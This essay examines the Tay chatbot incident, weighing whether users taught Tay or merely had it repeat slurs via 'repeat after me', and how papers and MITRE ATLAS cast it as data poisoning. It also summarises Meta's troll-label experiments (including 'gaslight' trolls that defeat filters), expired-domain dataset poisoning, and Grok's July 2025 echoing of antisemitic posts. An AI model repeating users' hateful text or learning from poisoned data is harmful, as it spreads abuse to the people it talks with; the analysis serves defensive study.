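Users' tweets to Tay had survived better than Tay's own. Counting the phrase "repeat after me" in those 122,000 tweets would give a rough idea of how often people used the command in public. The count would miss direct messages and everything people typed to Tay on Kik and GroupMe, where /pol/ users were also active. If Tay learned across all these services, a remark it made on Twitter could have come from a private conversation elsewhere.

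Mathur, Stavrakas and Singh (2016), in *Intelligence analysis of Tay Twitter bot*, collected tweets from both Tay and the users it talked to, sorted them by topic and modelled Tay's vocabulary. They wanted to devise a general score for chatbot intelligence, not to trace where Tay's remarks came from.

Most people know Tay's half of the conversations through screenshots, which are a poor sample. Heinz noted that they would contain the most inflammatory tweets and only a tiny fraction of the more than 90,000 that Tay sent. Few people take a screenshot of a dull, harmless answer, so we can't tell from screenshots whether offensive answers became more common during the day. Screenshots cropped in the way Ottenheimer described also make the case that Tay learned from users look stronger than it is.

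Microsoft's deletions distort the record in a different way. The company removed the worst tweets first, and if Thomas is right that most of those were dictated, anyone searching the remaining tweets would underestimate how often users dictated Tay's tweets. But Microsoft also removed replies that users had not dictated, including one it deleted while The Washington Post was writing about it.

Even an apparently complete screenshot can be hard to interpret. In one reproduced by Know Your Meme, a user asks whether the Holocaust happened and Tay answers "it was made up". The screenshot shows no command, but the answer would fit almost any question about whether something happened, so Tay needn't have learned it from Holocaust deniers. The screenshot shows a time of 10:25 p.m., but Twitter displayed times in the viewer's own time zone, so it's unclear whether Tay posted the answer before or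 after the instructions appeared on 4chan.

Microsoft's logs could do much to show whether users taught Tay or made it repeat them, if they recorded each message, Tay's reply and the part of the program that produced it. For the Gervais reply, they might show what text Tay drew on and when Tay acquired it. Better still, Microsoft could have asked a copy of Tay from launch and a copy from midnight the same neutral questions. If the later copy gave consistently more offensive answers, and staff hadn't changed anything else relevant, that would mean users had taught it.

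Thomas quotes a developer who had done a simple version of this investigation. The developer's own chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after its launch, and the developer used its logs to trace the racism to one particularly vitriolic user. Users clearly can teach a chatbot racism that quickly. The bot became milder as it picked up other people's words, though months later it still occasionally produced something racist.

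Hammond hoped Tay would return to explain the source of each of its tweets. Lee's post contains no such explanation, and the logs may no longer exist if Microsoft kept to the one-year limit mentioned on Tay's website.

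## How later research used the Tay episode

Tay soon became a standard case in research on AI security and chatbot safety. Security researchers cite it as an example of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a system learns from, while chatbot researchers cite it as a system that produced harmful content. Tay is an example of data poisoning only if it learned from its users. Nobody has established that it did, but most researchers who cite it this way state it as fact.

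### Tay as data poisoning

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) surveys more than ten years of research on attacks against machine learning. It distinguishes poisoning, which attacks a system's training, from attacks on the inputs of a finished system. In one early example of poisoning, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained ordinary words, and the filter then classified legitimate email as spam.

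Biggio and Roli write poisoning as one problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker chooses the poisoned examples $D_p$ to achieve

$$\max_{D_p} L(D_{val}, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the values the system adjusts as it learns. Training finds the $w^*$ that best fits the ordinary training data $D_{tr}$ and the attacker's additions together. The attacker chooses additions that make the resulting system perform as badly as possible on clean examples, $D_{val}$.

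The attack works only by changing $w^*$. For a chatbot that chooses replies from a stock of stored sentences, $w$ would include that stock. Repeating a user's words in a reply without changing the stock is therefore not poisoning. By this definition, the "repeat after me" tweets count as poisoning only if Tay also kept the dictated text and used it later.

Biggio and Roli write that Tay began making racist comments "after being poisoned", although the mechanism was unknown, and they use the case to argue that poisoning is not just "an academic exercise". Their other real-world example is an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky sabotaged competitors by uploading misleading files to VirusTotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files. Kaspersky denied it, and the attack may never have happened.

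MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, includes an entry called "Tay Poisoning" in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry records an attack by members of the public, whereas many of the other early entries are exercises in which researchers attacked a system to show that they could.

The entry has become more specific over time. An earlier version, in *Case Studies Page*, from the project that became ATLAS, has Twitter users coordinating to poison Tay's training data, with no mention of "repeat after me". In the current version, MITRE names 4chan users as the attackers and divides the attack into four steps:

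1. The attackers could reach Tay through Twitter.
2. Tay used its conversations as training data.
3. The attackers used "repeat after me" to skew that data towards racist language.
4. Tay's "internalization" of the language made it repeat the abuse, unprompted, to innocent users.

MITRE classifies the third step as "persistence", its category for ways attackers keep their hold on a system, such as leaving poisoned training data behind. But Russell Thomas looked for persistence in Tay's tweets and couldn't find it. The sources MITRE lists don't obviously provide evidence of it either. Peter Lee's apology never mentions the command, and the word "internalization" probably comes from IEEE Spectrum's account of the Ricky Gervais reply.

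*Case Studies Page* also describes a poisoning case with better evidence. Someone made many altered copies of one piece of ransomware and uploaded them to a virus-sharing platform. Several security companies then began classifying the copies as that family of ransomware, even though most of the copies wouldn't run. Investigators had both the bad data and evidence of a later change in how the companies' systems behaved, but the Tay case lacks evidence of such a change.

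### Later retellings

The most explicit account is in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, by Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020). They write, without giving a source, that after a "repeat after me" command Tay would "not only parrot the phrase" but also learn it and add it to its vocabulary.

Their main illustration is four tweets, from "humans are super cool" to praise of Hitler, which they present as what Tay wrote while it was learning. They leave out the messages Tay was answering, so a reader can't tell whether users dictated any of the four. They also write that Tay went from finding humans super cool to hating everybody "in minutes", but the times they print for those two tweets are more than twelve hours apart. Their examples of Tay's offensive replies include the tweet about smoking cannabis, which Tay sent a week later, during its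 accidental return.

The story hadn't changed much by 2025. Tallam (2025), in *Decoding the Black Box*, a paper on AI governance, writes that malicious users "exploited vulnerabilities in its learning algorithm" by flooding Tay with offensive language. The same version has reached professional and classroom teaching. ISACA's *Subverting AI's Intellect*, written for people who manage technology risks, lists Tay as a real-world example of data poisoning, as does a page of an open textbook, eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*

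If this is a mistake, it has practical consequences. Tallam concludes from Tay that developers need safeguards against data poisoning and hostile inputs. A company that guarded only against data poisoning would screen what its chatbot learns from, but this would not have stopped Tay from posting the tweets that users dictated.

### The "Instigator (Tay) effect"

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) made Tay's name a technical term. The paper classifies the harms done by chatbots that learn to converse from large collections of text, based on what goes wrong in the conversation.

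In the "Instigator (Tay) effect", the system itself generates harmful content. In the "Yea-Sayer (ELIZA) effect", it responds badly to something harmful that the user wrote, often by agreeing. For example, Zo, Tay's successor, answered a claim that women exaggerate their problems at work with "Heck women:(". The "Impostor effect" refers to dangerous advice, such as a voice assistant's muddled reply to someone asking about drinking while on a strong painkiller.

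This scheme doesn't depend on how Tay came to post what it did, so it is more robust than the security researchers' label. Tay is still an odd choice of name for the "instigator" effect. Dinan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a tweet about hating feminists, but if a user dictated that tweet, "instigator" is a poor description of Tay's role. They associate parroting users with ELIZA. They later treat Tay as a system from which hostile users drew out unsafe replies, which is accurate whether or not it learned anything.

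They also review possible remedies. Cleaning the training data can reduce how much offensive text a system produces unprompted, but users can still get such text out of it with the right prompts. This is at least consistent with what happened to Tay, whose source data Microsoft had cleaned. A second program can also check each reply and replace offensive ones with a stock answer, a kind of check that Tay evidently lacked.

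Dinan and colleagues provide software tests for developers to run before releasing a chatbot. They warn that the tests can reveal particular errors but can't prove that none remain. The same caution applies to Lee's assurance that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay.

### Where these authors got the story

None of these researchers cites Vincent for what happened to Tay. Biggio and Roli cite a 2017 Wired article. Dinan and colleagues cite a CNET story and the ethics paper by Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, who assume that Tay learned its remarks. Rivas and colleagues cite the technology news sites TechRepublic and ZDNet, along with Lee's post and Neff and Nagy's study. Tallam cites "Hern", 2016, presumably Alex Hern of The Guardian.

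Of the sources that don't cite Vincent, MITRE comes closest to doing so. It lists Lee's post, IEEE Spectrum and two databases of AI failures, one of which, the AI Incident Database, reproduces his article along with other reports. His clearest direct influence is on New America, which cited him on Tay's lack of a coherent ideology.

This is a small sample, and other papers may well cite him, but it gives no reason to credit The Verge with the standard account. Many outlets carried the idea that users taught Tay on the same day, and Microsoft's own first statement linked the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning.

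Vincent's more distinctive contribution was to search Tay's timeline and report that users had dictated many of the worst tweets. MITRE and Rivas and colleagues mention "repeat after me", but they describe it as the way users taught Tay, whereas Vincent treated it as a reason to doubt that users had taught Tay.

### Experiments on learning from hostile users

Whatever happened to Tay, a chatbot that does learn from the public will meet people who want to corrupt it. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and two colleagues, all at Meta, measured how much damage such people can do and how much of it developers can prevent.

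Ju and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, rather than a chatbot. Paid workers had written and labelled the messages for an earlier project. The researchers divided these messages among simulated users, about ten each, and decided how honestly each user would label them. "Helpers" always gave the right label. The standard "troll" gave the wrong one 80% of the time. Each training set had only 200 messages, from roughly 20 users, and in the main experiments half the users were trolls.

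The team then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, of which 100 were unsafe. They averaged its accuracy on the safe messages with its accuracy on the unsafe ones, so a classifier that labelled every message safe would have an error rate of 50% rather than 10%.

The error rate was 4% with helpers alone and 31% when half the users were trolls. Removing every bad label would have lowered it to 8% rather than 4%, because the classifier would have had fewer examples to learn from.

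Developers don't know which labels are bad, so Ju and colleagues tried to detect them. They trained the classifier on part of the data, had it predict labels for the rest, and treated a label as suspicious if it disagreed with the prediction. One method removed each message with a suspicious label. Another removed all messages from any user with too many suspicious labels. A combined method removed the worst users and then any remaining suspicious messages.

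| Method | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Trolls who label everything safe | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

*Error rates in the experiments by Ju and colleagues.*

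A user's record helps because a single disagreement with the classifier is weak evidence. If the classifier leans slightly towards calling a message unsafe and the user has labelled it safe, either could be wrong. But if the same user has contradicted the classifier on seven messages out of ten, the user's labels are probably unreliable.

Judging people only by their record did worse against standard trolls than judging single messages. Ju and colleagues think that removing everything a user contributed is too severe, because even a troll labels some messages correctly, and a set of 200 messages is too small to lose many correct labels. The combined method did best because it used both kinds of evidence. Against standard trolls, it caught 83% of the bad labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were bad.

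They also tried a gentler version, which gives each message $x$ a trust score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(\text{the same user's other messages})$$

Here $f$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over that user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the message itself gets. Removing messages with low scores reduced the error rate against standard trolls to 15%.

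No method beat ordinary training against "gaslight" trolls, who submit only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and label them all safe. Most did worse. This is the most worrying result for chatbots, because one that learns by imitating its users gets no labels and treats whatever they type as acceptable, which amounts to labelling everything safe. Most of the people who targeted Tay were much less subtle, and a filter would have recognised many of their slurs.

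Ju and colleagues also used conversations from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the US public and its developers described as continually learning. Paid reviewers judged 31% of people's messages to be poor and 42% of those, or about 13% of the total, to be rude or inappropriate. On a sample of 527 messages from 81 conversations, using the trust score identified bad messages better than judging each message alone.

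That is encouraging, but the test covered only detection. They didn't retrain BlenderBot 3 on the messages that passed, and they left open whether errors would accumulate or be corrected over repeated rounds of learning. The 31% error rate in the main experiment probably overstates the danger to a large service, which would have far more data and perhaps a smaller share of trolls.

Attackers can also poison training data without talking to a chatbot. In another case in ATLAS, researchers from Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere studied large datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users of the dataset would download. The researchers found this feasible for ten popular datasets, and MITRE reports that poisoning as little as 0.01% of the data can be enough. This is relevant to Vincent's closing question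 about how to teach AI from public data.

The experiments show that people can corrupt a system that trains on data they supply, which is the danger named in The Verge's headline. They can't show that this caused Tay's tweets, because that depends on how Tay used its conversations.

### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised a few days later and gave a more specific explanation than Microsoft ever gave for Tay. It blamed a change to the code around the language model, not the model itself. The change had added instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. When a post contained extremist views, Grok echoed them.

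By xAI's account, the fault lay in Grok's instructions, which led it to take its views from the current conversation, not from anything lasting that users had taught it. This is closer to echoing than to learning, although Grok put the views into its own words, while Tay often just repeated users' words.
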